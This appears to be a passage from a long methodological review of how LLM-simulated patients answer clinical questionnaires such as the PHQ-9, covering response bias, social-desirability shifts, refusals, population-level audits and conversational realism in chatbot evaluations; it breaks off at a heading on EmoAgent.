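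Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical procedure that copies how often people choose each answer and how the answers to different items go together. They fitted it to the answers of 163 of the employees and used it to generate artificial answers for the other 100. On their scale of similarity, the copula scored 0.82 and the best of the 37 language models 0.81, while the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89. The copula copies the correlations from which researchers infer factors, although it does not portray a person or have an attitude to work. It had an advantage over the language models because it was fitted to other employees' answers, while they were given only profiles.

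Invariance tests don't prove that a construct exists in people either, which is why Kroenke and colleagues compared PHQ-9 scores with interviews. With personas, an evaluator can run experiments instead. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one detail of a profile at a time. Switching between manager and non-manager shifted the answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, close to the 0.46 that separated real managers from their colleagues. Switching gender shifted them by only 0.06, and real employees showed no reliable gender difference. The answers clearly depended on the profile, and the effects were roughly the right size, although a model could produce them using information about what managers are typically like.

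A more demanding experiment would use personas whose symptoms don't go together in the usual way, such as a trainee who sleeps badly and is tired because of a newborn baby, but who enjoys life and eats well. If the model answers for this character, only the scores on the sleep and energy items should be high. If it answers from its general idea of depression, the mood and appetite scores will be high too.

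## How answering habits distort the scores

A model that tends to pick high numbers on any rating scale will overstate a simulated user's symptoms on the PHQ-9, because a higher number on any item raises the depression score. This can happen even when the model can accurately describe how a mildly depressed trainee feels. Psychologists call a tendency to favor one part of a scale regardless of an item's content a response bias. It is one reason a questionnaire may lack measurement invariance between simulated users and patients.

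### Kinds of answering habit

The best-known answering habit in surveys is agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the bias is about 10% in people. Language models don't reliably show it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a test with 37,975 variations of survey-style questions, in which models tended to answer "No" in English. In that paper's own tests, some models leaned strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no.

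Socially desirable answering means choosing the answers that make the respondent look good. On the PHQ-9 it lowers the total, since few people want to admit that they feel like a failure. Some models also prefer a position or label, such as the last option or the letter B. The PHQ-9 lists its answers from "not at all" to "nearly every day", so a preference for the last option looks like severe depression.

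Other respondents avoid the ends of the scale. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports that simulated patients answer "not at all" on the PHQ-9 less often than people with the same total scores, so they seem to avoid the lower end. Finally, a model may refuse to answer, for example by pointing out that it is an AI and does not sleep.

### Separating a trait from a habit

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from response bias. They gave 56 models 29 instruments. Five were the scales of a 300-item personality questionnaire, and the other 24 measured willingness to take risks, through questions or choices such as lotteries. They compared the results with existing data from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk. In the main analysis, the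 models answered each item in a new conversation at temperature zero.

The analysis rests on an equation for a single answer:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to item j, m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait level, bᵢ is their response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The key kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item, on which a high answer indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

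When one averages over many items, the noise largely disappears. The forward-keyed items then average θ + b and the reverse-keyed items average 2m − θ + b. An anxious person agrees that they worry and disagrees that they keep their cool, so the trait pushes the two averages apart. A respondent who likes high numbers agrees with both statements, so the bias pushes both averages up. The covariance of the two averages across respondents is

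Cov(forward, reverse) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

where σ² is the variance across respondents. A negative correlation between the averages therefore means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias.

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. The pattern was the same for the other four traits, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.75 in people and +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Five models gave the same number to every item, but without them the correlation for neuroticism was still +0.59.

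If ρ is this correlation, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, that share is 9% in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, it ranged from 9% to 16% of the variation between people and from 81% to 90% of the variation between models. These percentages describe how respondents differ from one another, so they do not mean that most of each answer is bias.

More capable models had less bias, but the trend was modest. Among the 46 models with public weights, which had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the amount of bias was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. The ten proprietary models, including GPT-5.4, had less bias than these. Their bias matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the typical person's on openness and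 extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but bias is probably a smaller problem with a strong commercial model than with a small open one.

Some models were also biased toward high numbers and others toward low ones, so evaluators can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

### What this means for the PHQ-9

The PHQ-9 has no reverse-keyed items. With k equal to +1 throughout, the midpoint drops out of the equation, and the expected total is

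9(θ + b)

where θ is now the average answer, from 0 to 3, that fits the persona's symptoms. The total depends only on the sum of trait and bias, so different combinations can produce the same score:

| | Trait (θ) | Bias (b) | PHQ-9 total | Average answer on reversed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Persona B | 1.2 | 0 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

Both personas score above the threshold of 10, but without the bias, persona A would score 7.2, which is in the range for mild depression. An evaluator cannot tell the two apart by analyzing the nine answers, even after repeating the form many times.

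The evaluator could measure the bias by adding reversed items, such as how often the character has slept well or enjoyed their usual activities. The midpoint of the scale is 1.5, so the expected answer to a reversed item is 3 − θ + b, which gives 2.6 for persona A and 1.8 for persona B. The evaluator can then recover the bias by averaging the forward and reversed results and subtracting the midpoint. For persona A, that is (1.2 + 2.6)/2 − 1.5 = 0.4.

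The calculation assumes that the reversed items are true opposites, which is only roughly right because a person may have many nights that are neither good nor bad. The GAD-7 has the same weakness as the PHQ-9 because all seven of its items count toward anxiety.

### Consistent answers do not solve the problem

Cronbach's alpha only measures whether a questionnaire's items rise and fall together, and a response bias moves all nine PHQ-9 items in the same direction. A high alpha can therefore come from the bias, though evaluators sometimes cite it as evidence that the questionnaire works with their simulated users.

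Meyer and colleagues could test this because their instruments ranged from entirely forward-keyed to evenly balanced. They reversed the scores of reverse-keyed items, as usual, and calculated how strongly each instrument's items correlated with one another. In models, these correlations depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items (r = −0.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha could be negative. In people, consistency also fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, but much less (r = −0.41), and balanced instruments stayed reliable.

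The result held under all ten prompting conditions. It doesn't seem to come from trouble with negation, since the correlations between forward and reverse averages hardly changed when the researchers left out reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation.

On a form like the PHQ-9, simulated users should produce a high alpha whether their answers reflect symptoms or an answering habit. Balanced keying would remove this ambiguity, but it would not by itself make the scores valid. Contreras wrote a roughly balanced set of items for language models, and the scores still barely predicted behaviour.

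The PANAS looks better protected because it lists both positive and negative feelings. A bias toward high ratings raises the scores on both lists, so it cancels out if an evaluator subtracts the average negative rating from the average positive rating. The evaluator can also spot a model that gives every word a 4.

However, positive and negative feelings are not opposites, so high scores on both lists can be correct. The two averages are p + b and n + b, where p and n are the true levels of positive and negative feeling and b is the shift caused by the answering habit. Two averages can't determine three unknowns. If the items on one list were true reversals of those on the other, n would follow from p, and the averages would be enough to determine both p and b.

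In the counselling study by Mandal and colleagues, improvement required the positive and negative lists to move in opposite directions, so a general shift toward higher or lower ratings could not have counted as improvement. For users with a negative attitude, both averages fell. The users may have felt less of everything, or GPT-4o, the judge, may have used lower numbers the second time. The lists give even less protection against socially desirable answering, which raises the positive ratings and lowers the negative ones, just as a real improvement in mood would.

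### From models to personas

The percentages that Meyer and colleagues report come from models answering in their default state, and they may not hold for simulated users, because the share of variation due to bias depends on how much the respondents differ in the trait. Suppose response bias has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If the trait has a standard deviation of 0.2, bias accounts for 80% of the variation. If an evaluator writes personas that range from healthy to severely depressed and the trait's standard deviation rises to 0.8, the share falls to 20%, although the bias is the same size.

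In studies with personas, the choice of characters affects how much of the variation in scores is attributed to the model. In the ADHD study, where severity ranged from low to high, the choice of model hardly affected the questionnaire scores. In the eating disorder study, Haase and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to the model and only 14% to the case. All five of their cases were ill, so the characters differed less than in the ADHD study. The 49% also includes differences in how the models portrayed the patients, so it is not an estimate of response bias.

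Many evaluations use one model to play every simulated user. A constant bias in that model's answers then shifts every score by the same amount. This can change which users meet a clinical threshold, but not how they rank.

Nor does it affect changes in score. If θ₁ and θ₂ are a persona's trait levels before and after a conversation, the change in the PHQ-9 total is

9(θ₂ + b) − 9(θ₁ + b) = 9(θ₂ − θ₁)

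and the bias cancels. This is a good argument for measuring simulated users twice, and it means that the findings of Meyer and colleagues do not by themselves discredit evaluations such as EmoAgent.

The bias no longer cancels out if the conversation changes it. This could happen because the simulated user usually sees the chat history when answering the second questionnaire but not the first. A rise of 0.2 in b adds 1.8 points to the total even if the character feels the same, so an evaluator who treats every increase as deterioration would report harm where there was none. No one has measured how much a chat changes response bias in simulated users.

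It also fails when answers reach the end of the scale. A severely depressed persona with a trait level of 2.7 and a bias of 0.4 has a sum of 3.1, but no answer can exceed 3, so the total is already 27. If the conversation makes the character worse and the trait rises to 3, the true total rises by 2.7 points while the observed total stays at 27. The evaluation would miss harm to severely depressed users, who are its main concern. A bias toward low numbers can hide improvement in the same way when a mild persona is already near zero.

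Haase and colleagues found a pattern that fits this problem. In the four models whose total scores rose when their characters talked to a neutral listener, scores for restricting food rose by 0.21 to 0.74 points. Scores for concern about body shape, which were already close to the maximum, rose by only 0.01 to 0.11 points.

### Answers that make the character look well

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of socially desirable answering in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. In late 2023, they gave several models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many questions appeared in each prompt. As the number rose from one to 20, GPT-4's scores moved toward the desirable end on all five traits, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Neuroticism, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on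 a 1-to-5 scale.

The shift probably occurred because the models recognised the test. GPT-4 could identify a personality survey from only five questions more than 90% of the time. Telling it that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once. Rewording or shuffling the questions made little difference. Reverse-coding all the items cut the shift to 0.54 standard deviations, so a habit of agreeing may explain part of it but not all.

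Larger and newer models shifted more, the opposite of the trend Meyer and colleagues found for response bias. The two findings are compatible, because a more capable model may be more sensitive to an item's content and also quicker to recognise what kind of test the item belongs to.

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, applied the same idea to clinical forms. Four OpenAI models answered as "a random member of the public", either one item at a time in separate conversations or with the whole form in one prompt. Each model completed each version 100 times. The average PHQ-9 totals were:

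| Model | One item at a time | Whole form |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| o1-mini | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| o1 | 13.5 | 11.2 |

Answers shifted significantly toward healthier ones in 14 of the 16 comparisons across the PHQ-9, the GAD-7, an alcohol questionnaire and a lifestyle questionnaire. Scores on the GAD-7 fell by 3.2 to 8.2 points. One exception was GPT-4o mini, which reported more drinking when it saw the whole alcohol questionnaire.

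It is less certain that the models were favoring socially desirable answers. People in the general population average about 3 on the PHQ-9, so the whole-form scores are more realistic for a random member of the public. The strange single-item scores correspond to answers near the middle of the scale, which a model might give because it has so little information. O'Malley objects that answers to single alcohol items were not near the middle. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because the two versions also differ in length and overall tone.

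Whatever the cause, changing only the format moved GPT-4o mini's score from "moderately severe" to "mild" depression. To interpret a simulated user's PHQ-9 score, readers therefore need to know how the evaluator presented the items. The effect may be smaller for personas described as depressed, because the model has less to guess, and newer models may behave differently.

A detailed persona does not necessarily prevent a model from giving socially desirable answers. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models answer a personality questionnaire as 50 personas with known traits. Each persona answered once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. With those instructions, every model's answers on ordinary rating scales shifted significantly toward the desirable end of all five traits.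 This shows that models can make a persona's answers more desirable when told to, but not how often they do so without such instructions.

Okada and colleagues reduced the effect by asking the models to choose between statements that are equally desirable or undesirable. For example, a model might have to choose whether "Often feel blue" or "Don't put my mind on the task at hand" describes its persona more accurately. With this format, scores shifted significantly in only four of 45 combinations of model and trait. However, the scores correlated somewhat less strongly with the personas' intended traits, although most correlations stayed at 0.50 or higher.

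This remedy is hard to apply to the PHQ-9. All nine items measure the same condition, so choosing between poor sleep and low mood gives little information about how severe the depression is. An evaluator would have to pair each symptom with an equally unflattering statement about something else, and the clinical thresholds would no longer apply.

Reversed items don't reveal socially desirable answering either. A character who wants to appear healthy denies sleeping badly and claims to sleep well, as a healthy character would. As Meyer and colleagues point out, desirability therefore appears in their equation as a difference in the trait, not as bias. To detect it, an evaluator has to compare the answers with something outside the questionnaire, such as the persona's stated symptoms or what the character says in conversation.

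### Refusals and translations

Models often decline to answer questionnaires written for people. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave six models 777 questions from 21 questionnaires. The models gave valid answers to 70.12% of them on average, and GPT-4 to only 56.52%. A short instruction to play someone taking a psychological test and answer from real feelings raised the average to 90.40% and GPT-4's rate to 97.70%.

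The instruction changed the scores slightly. Subscales that rose gained an average of 3.3% of the maximum score, and those that fell lost an average of 2.1%. There is no way to tell whether the scores are more accurate with or without the instruction, because a model without a role has no known correct score.

Simulated users already have a role, so they probably refuse less often than a model without one. Their refusals can still bias a result if they depend on which answer the model would have given. O'Malley's models sometimes refused items about mental illness or self-harm, and O'Malley repeated those requests until each version had 100 complete sets. If a model refuses mainly when the character would report suicidal thoughts "nearly every day", repeating the request replaces the most serious answers with milder ones and lowers the average. Evaluators should report the number of refusals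 on each item.

Xie and colleagues also translated the questionnaires into seven other languages. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in at least one language differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum. For instance, models scored 6.4% lower in Japanese and 5.8% lower in German on a measure of optimism. A 5% difference would be 1.35 points on the PHQ-9, enough to move a persona across a threshold.

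The cause of these differences is uncertain. The researchers used machine translation and checked only a sample of the translations, so some items may have changed meaning. The models may also have learned different habits or cultural norms from texts in each language. The risk is greatest if an evaluator compares chatbots in several languages and attributes every difference to the chatbots.

### Checking for habits

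The most direct check is to add reversed versions of the clinical items and apply the calculation above. The evaluator should present them separately from the standard PHQ-9, because extra questions could change the answers to the original nine. Positive statements such as "I slept well" are better than negations such as "I did not sleep badly", which language models often handle poorly. A bias measured on a personality questionnaire is no substitute, because Meyer and colleagues found that biases were less stable across different kinds of instrument than within one.

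Rewording a questionnaire shows whether its scores depend on familiar phrases. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, models answered items about the same value less consistently when the wording gave fewer clues to what the items measured. A similar drop in consistency on a reworded PHQ-9 would suggest that the model had been recognising depression items instead of working out each symptom from the persona. But stable scores would not rule out a bias, since the desirability effect in GPT-4 persisted after rewording.

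To find a preference for a position or label, the evaluator can shuffle the answer options or reverse them, so that they run from "nearly every day" to "not at all". If the same persona scores 12 with one order and 8 with the other, the order affects the score. Reversing the options for the whole form does not remove the bias, because all nine items still share it. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing them for only half of the items, which might separate trait from bias without new questions, but they have not tested this.

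A persona with no symptoms provides a simple baseline. Its PHQ-9 total should be close to zero, and a total of 4 would suggest a bias toward high numbers. The evaluator needs to describe a healthy person rather than leave the persona out, because models without a persona in the eating disorder study averaged anywhere from 0.17 to 5.45 on a scale that ends at 6.

A baseline persona with no symptoms can't reveal a bias toward low numbers, because answers can't go below zero. Detecting that bias requires a persona who has every symptom nearly every day. Extreme personas are also the easiest to answer for, and an answering habit may have more influence when the persona's description leaves the right answer unclear. The models that Haase and colleagues tested gave their healthy persona almost no symptoms but rated the mildest patient far too high. An evaluator should therefore add a few mild and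 moderate personas whose symptoms a clinician has specified item by item, and compare each answer with the specification.

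## Whether simulated patients resemble real populations

A group of simulated users can misrepresent a chatbot's real users even if each one is believable. Suppose an evaluator simulates 100 people with depression, and all 100 sleep badly, feel worthless and have lost their appetite. A clinician reading any one case would find nothing wrong, because some patients have all three symptoms. The problem appears only when someone compares the whole group with real patients, many of whom sleep well. Keough (2026) made such a comparison on a large scale in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*.

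### An audit of 28,800 simulated patients

Keough used four inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, because developers who need thousands of simulated patients would probably choose models at that price. Each persona consisted of four facts: race or ethnicity (five groups), gender identity (cisgender or transgender man or woman), income (three levels) and marital status (single or married). Each of the 120 combinations appeared as both a clinician's intake record and a first-person self-description, and every model responded to each version 30 times.

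The prompt asked for the answers statistically likely for such a person in the United States. It named four questionnaires, including the PHQ-8 and GAD-7, and requested only item scores. Keough compared the PHQ-8 totals, which run from 0 to 24, with 2005 to 2018 data from NHANES, a national health survey. NHANES does not record gender identity, so Keough used only the 14,400 responses for cisgender personas in these comparisons.

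To check individual cases, Keough applied a rule from the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. A person can't be diagnosed with major depression without low mood or loss of interest, so a simulated patient with a total of 10 or more passed only if at least one of those two items scored 2 or 3. Of the 9,590 patients with such totals, 2.7% broke the rule. Because the rule is lenient, Keough also kept each patient's total and redrew the eight answers at random from those the same model had given for the same group. Of these scrambled patients, 10.4% broke the rule. High totals were clearly linked to the core symptoms of depression in three of the models, but GLM-4.7's patients broke the rule about as often as its scrambled ones.

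As a population, the simulated patients were far too depressed:

| Group | Survey average | Excess in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | +4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | +3.77 |
| Asian | 2.16 | +3.92 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | +3.96 |
| Low income | 4.25 | +5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | +3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | +2.75 |

Part of the excess for low incomes arises because the low-income personas were also on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and people on Medicaid score higher than other poor adults. Compared with low-income adults on Medicaid, the personas still scored 4.21 points too high.

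Mild symptoms were the norm among the simulated patients but not among adults in the survey. More than half of the simulated patients (55.3%) scored between 5 and 9, compared with 15.4% of adults, most of whom (77.1%) scored between 0 and 4. At the usual threshold of 10, 18.2% of the simulated patients would count as cases, compared with 7.5% of adults. Yet none of the 14,400 simulated patients scored 20 or more, whereas 0.6% of adults did.

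Differences between racial groups also changed. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults on average, and Hispanic adults scored 0.24 points higher. In the simulation, they scored 0.13 and 0.03 points lower, though neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The Black-White figure is an average across four models, two of which produced a gap in the right direction but too small, while the other two reversed it. Differences this small mean little for any one patient, but a researcher using these simulated patients to look for racial disparities could wrongly conclude that there were none.

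When a model answered the same prompt twice, the two totals fell in different severity bands about a third of the time (35.4% for intake records, 32.2% for self-descriptions). More than half of these changes crossed the threshold of 10. Keough treats this as instability, but whether it is a fault depends on what a run represents. Based on the survey's distribution, two randomly chosen adults would fall in different bands about 38% of the time, so the model's rate is unremarkable if each run represents a new member of the group. But if the runs are supposed to describe one patient, that patient may count as a case on one run and not on the next, and an evaluator who measures the patient before and after a chat has to allow for this variation.

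Finally, Keough calculated how strongly each pair of PHQ-8 items correlated within each group and compared the groups' correlations, after matching them for severity. The distance between groups A and B is

d = √Σ(rᴬⱼₖ − rᴮⱼₖ)²

where rⱼₖ is the correlation between items j and k. Racial groups were 0.17 to 0.21 apart, transgender and cisgender groups 0.41 to 0.54, and income groups 0.37 to 0.80. All of these distances were larger than chance would explain. Even 0.80 is a moderate difference, equivalent to about 0.1 for a typical pair of items.

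These correlations are hard to interpret. Thirty answers to one prompt differ only by chance, so correlations among them show which of a model's random choices vary together, not which symptoms occur together in different people. Keough removed the differences between prompts and still found larger distances for income and gender identity than for race. This rules out a simple mixing effect, but the variation that remains is only chance. A statistical model with a single depression factor also fitted the survey better than it fitted any simulated group. Its fit was still acceptable for most groups in two of the four language models, which may explain why another study of synthetic answers reported a good fit.

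### Why the errors are hard to correct

An evaluator who knows that the scores are about four points too high might subtract 4 from every total. High-income personas would then score 1.25 points too low, and low-income personas would score about 1.5 points too high, or 0.2 points too high using the Medicaid comparison. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the differences between groups, so the racial differences would still be missing.

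Subtracting a different amount for each group would correct the group averages, but only for groups the survey covers. It has no figures for transgender people, whose personas scored about three points higher than cisgender ones, so the correction for them is unknown. Corrections calculated separately for race, gender, income and relationship status would also be off by about 0.4 points for some combinations of these traits, because the gender gap in the simulation varies with income. That error is small compared with the variation between runs, but it would recur throughout a large dataset.

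Even a perfect correction of the averages wouldn't establish which severity band a single simulated patient belongs in. Taking the most common band over several runs helps with some models. The result was 90% repeatable with five runs for DeepSeek-V3 and seven for Gemini-3-Flash, but GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.7 did not reach that level within 15. Subtracting points from a total also doesn't change which symptoms occur together or add the missing severe cases.

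Changing models reduces one problem but worsens another. GLM-4.7's scores were closest to the survey, at 2.7 points too high on average, but they changed band and broke the diagnostic rule most often. DeepSeek-V3's scores were the most stable and the most consistent with the rule, but they were 4.8 points too high.

Keough concedes that a developer can correct the average of the simulated scores, but argues that none of these corrections fixes the shape of their distribution. That seems right, and even correcting the average has limited value, because anyone with the survey data needed to do this already knows the group's real average.

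In Keough's test on 12 of the 120 groups, setting the temperature to 0 made the answers more stable overall, but much more for some models than others. The chance that two runs fell in different bands dropped from 31.7% to 13.1% overall. For GPT-4o-mini it dropped from 37.3% to 1.6%, but for GLM-4.7 only from 41.4% to 37.8%, which could be chance.

The steadier answers at temperature 0 were not more accurate. In 15 of the 48 combinations of model and group, between 20% and 80% of the ordinary runs reached the threshold of 10. Temperature 0 put each of these combinations on one side of the threshold, which hid that they were borderline. In about a third of the combinations, the answer at temperature 0 fell outside the middle half of the ordinary answers. Temperature 0 also did little to reduce the excess of cases, because in 93.8% of combinations its result matched the majority of ordinary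 runs on whether the persona reached 10.

### How much of the gap is real

The models never saw the wording of the questions, so the audit tested what they remembered of the PHQ-8. When Keough later asked all four models to list its items, they gave the standard items in the right order every time. They evidently knew the questionnaire, but they might have answered differently if they had been shown the text. *The Average Patient*, which showed 17 models the full wording, also found scores that were too high for the severity in the prompt, so the missing text is unlikely to explain all of the excess.

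The personas also included very little detail. If a model is asked for the likely answers of a married, middle-income White woman, nothing in that description suggests severe depression. The absence of scores of 20 or more is therefore weak evidence that these models can't portray it. Keough accepts that one fixed description can't be expected to produce as much variation as a population and, as *The Average Patient* notes, withdrew an earlier result about scores varying too little. But the lack of detail doesn't explain why the scores were so high. The most common total in the survey is 0 and the median is 2, whereas in the simulation they were 8 and 7.

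Another part of the gap may come from how the survey was given. Until 2020, NHANES interviewers asked the questions in person, and people admit to fewer embarrassing symptoms when speaking to an interviewer. In the 2021–2023 round, people answered on a computer, and the average score rose from 2.98 to 3.97, probably in part because depression had become more common. Compared with this newer round, the simulated scores were still at least 1.8 points too high in every group.

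The prompt also described a screening, and people who see a doctor tend to be more depressed than the general population. Keough had no human sample that answered under the same conditions, but estimated from published figures that primary care patients average between 4.6 and 5.6, compared with 7.0 for the simulated patients. An online panel averaged 6.4, although people who volunteer for such panels tend to report more depressive symptoms than the public does. The models probably overstate depression, but the excess could range from about one point to more than four, depending on whom the personas should represent.

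Stronger models might do better, since the audit tested cheap models available in early 2026, but there is little evidence of this so far. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that 37 models released up to mid-2026 produced simulated employees who were too consistent, varied too little and resembled one another across models. In *The Average Patient*, larger models within a family were not reliably more varied, and none of 52 configurations, some with reasoning switched on, reached more than 57% of the variety found in people. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

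### Personas with clinical detail

Evaluators who test chatbots usually give their personas a history and a disorder. They decide how many of their simulated users are ill, so the audit's finding that too many personas reached the threshold does not undermine their work. They can also get severe cases by asking for them. The audit's results on race matter to them mainly if they change a persona's race to test whether the chatbot treats people equally, because any difference in scores could come from the model playing the user rather than the chatbot.

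*The Average Patient* tested whether simulated patients' symptoms vary as real patients' do, which matters for any persona. It compared each simulated response with those of real people who had exactly the same total score. The paper attributes its results to models answering every item at the level typical of the severity they are told to portray. On the PHQ-9, a mildly depressed character would then score 1 on each of the nine items, for a total of 9. A moderately depressed character would score 2 on each, for 18, and a severely depressed one 3 on each, for 27.

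The totals roughly followed this pattern. The median was 12 for mild depression, 17 for moderate, 21 for moderately severe and 25 for severe, so it was above the intended band at every level except severe. This would explain why the PHQ-9 put the simulated patients in Steenstra and colleagues' study in nearly the right order but often in the wrong category. Among real people with totals from 15 to 24, between 10% and 15% of answers were "not at all", compared with no more than 4.5% among the simulated patients.

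People who pretend to be ill underuse the answer "not at all" less than models do. *The Average Patient* reanalysed data from 39 healthy students who had filled in a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress as if they had been injured, supposedly to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often.

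Longer personas made simulated patients' answers more varied, but still less varied than those of real people. The study used the 12 TalkDep personas, of 300 to 580 words each, and 400 intake forms from CACTUS. In seven models, one-line personas typically produced 16% of the variety found among people with the same total scores, compared with 41% for TalkDep personas and 39% for CACTUS forms. The forms contain enough information for every client to answer differently, but across all 17 models only 43% to 68% of the clients' PHQ-9 answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people. Most of the differences between clients evidently were not reflected in their answers.

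The same thing happened in conversation, which matters more for testing a chatbot. An interviewer asked the simulated patients a fixed set of questions about the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, and two language models rated the transcripts. Of the TalkDep patients with at least moderate depression, 81% to 100% appeared to have all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, depending on the model simulating them, compared with 45% to 80% of real people with the same total scores. A chatbot that assumed every depressed user had every symptom would rarely be wrong about these simulated patients.

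Giving the model a real survey respondent's symptoms as private background restored half to two thirds of the missing variety. An evaluator can do this by stating which symptoms the character has and which they don't, without writing a longer life story. The drawback is that a PHQ-9 given before the conversation then only checks whether the model reports the symptoms it was assigned.

### How simulated patients talk

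An interview with fixed questions reveals little about how someone would talk to a chatbot unprompted. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients' conversations with 1,398 conversations between people about depression and similar problems. For each human conversation, a language model played the person seeking help, using that person's profile, and another model played the therapist. Seven models played the patients, each with two published methods: Patient-Ψ, which builds a patient from beliefs and thoughts as described in cognitive behavioural therapy, and Roleplay-doh, which follows rules written by experts.

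People wrote or spoke an average of 18 words per message, while simulated patients produced between 64 and 319, depending on the model and method. The simulated patients also varied less from one another. On a measure of vocabulary richness, the standard deviation was 24 among people and between 7 and 10 among simulated patients.

Simulated patients almost never made small talk or gave a neutral reply after the opening, whereas 30% to 50% of real people were emotionally neutral at any given point. Simulated patients also tended to start out negative and become positive within a few turns, as if therapy were working quickly. Real people's moods changed less and in less uniform ways.

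Hoang and colleagues combined their measures into a score from 0 to 100 for resemblance to the human conversations. The best combination of model and method of constructing the patient scored 61.8 and used Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the study. The worst scored 33.3 and used the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Patient-Ψ did better than Roleplay-doh with six of the seven models and about equally well with the seventh. Improving how the patient is constructed may therefore help an evaluator more than using a more capable model.

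Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations at least four places apart in the ranking. Their majority choice agreed with the ranking in 92% of cases. They described the less realistic patients as too polished and self-aware. This qualifies the idea that simulated patients look realistic individually. The audit checked them by applying a single arithmetic rule to questionnaire scores, and people who read the conversations may notice faults that the rule can't detect.

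The human conversations were all acted or crowdsourced, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge, rather than taken from real therapy. About two thirds were text chats between crowdworkers, and the rest were counselling transcripts. Typed chats between strangers may still be a reasonable comparison for evaluators of chatbots, but the exact figure of 18 words would be a poor target. The rapid improvement may also be partly due to the simulated therapist, since people in the original conversations were talking to someone else.

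### Representative samples and hard cases

How much all this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose the aim is to estimate how often a chatbot harms its users. That rate is

H = Σ w₉h₉

where w₉ is the share of users who belong to group g and h₉ is the rate of harm in that group. If a chatbot harms 40% of severely depressed users who hide their condition, 2% of everyone else, and 1% of users belong to the vulnerable group, the overall rate is about 2.4%. An evaluator who made half of the simulated users vulnerable would report 21%, even if every simulated conversation were perfectly realistic. A deterioration rate such as EmoAgent's depends in the same way on which personas its designers chose.

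A search for dangerous failures, like the one by Weilnhammer and colleagues, needs plausible users, but they don't have to appear in the same proportions as in the real population. Most of Keough's findings therefore don't count against this kind of test. Matching the population could even make the test worse, because a sample of 100 people that matched the survey would probably include no more than one with a PHQ-8 score of 20 or above.

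Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) make this argument about simulated users in general in *Persona Generators*. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that creates personas, and kept the versions whose personas gave the widest range of answers. On questionnaires not used in this process, the best program's personas scored 0.82 on a measure of how much of the possible range they covered, compared with 0.73 for personas drawn from a collection based on US demographics.

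Paglieri and colleagues add that an evaluator whose personas cover the whole range can later select them in the right proportions to match any population. This works only if the evaluator knows those proportions from data on people and each persona behaves like the people it represents. If almost none of the TalkDep patients lack several symptoms, choosing more or fewer of them would not produce many who do.

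VERA-MH, which tests how chatbots respond to suicidal users, shows how hard it is to cover the relevant cases. Its first version had ten personas, none of them young people, and *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) acknowledges that these could not represent everyone who seeks help from a chatbot. Belli and colleagues used clinical guidance so that their personas would cover several risk factors, demographic characteristics and ways of disclosing risk.

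In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who read conversations from an early version found that the simulated users mostly conveyed the level of risk in their instructions. The users' openness about that risk matched the instructions exactly in only a minority of cases, though most mismatches were by a single category. Chatbots have the most trouble recognising risk in users who reveal little, so an evaluator who includes such users should read the transcripts to check that they held back as instructed.

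## What a change in score after a conversation shows

A simulated user whose PHQ-9 score starts five points too high can still show whether a conversation made things worse, as long as the error is the same before and after. EmoAgent (Qiu et al., released April 2025, published November 2025) relies on this assumption. It reports how often a score rose after a chat, not an absolute level of depression.

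### How EmoAgent measured deterioration

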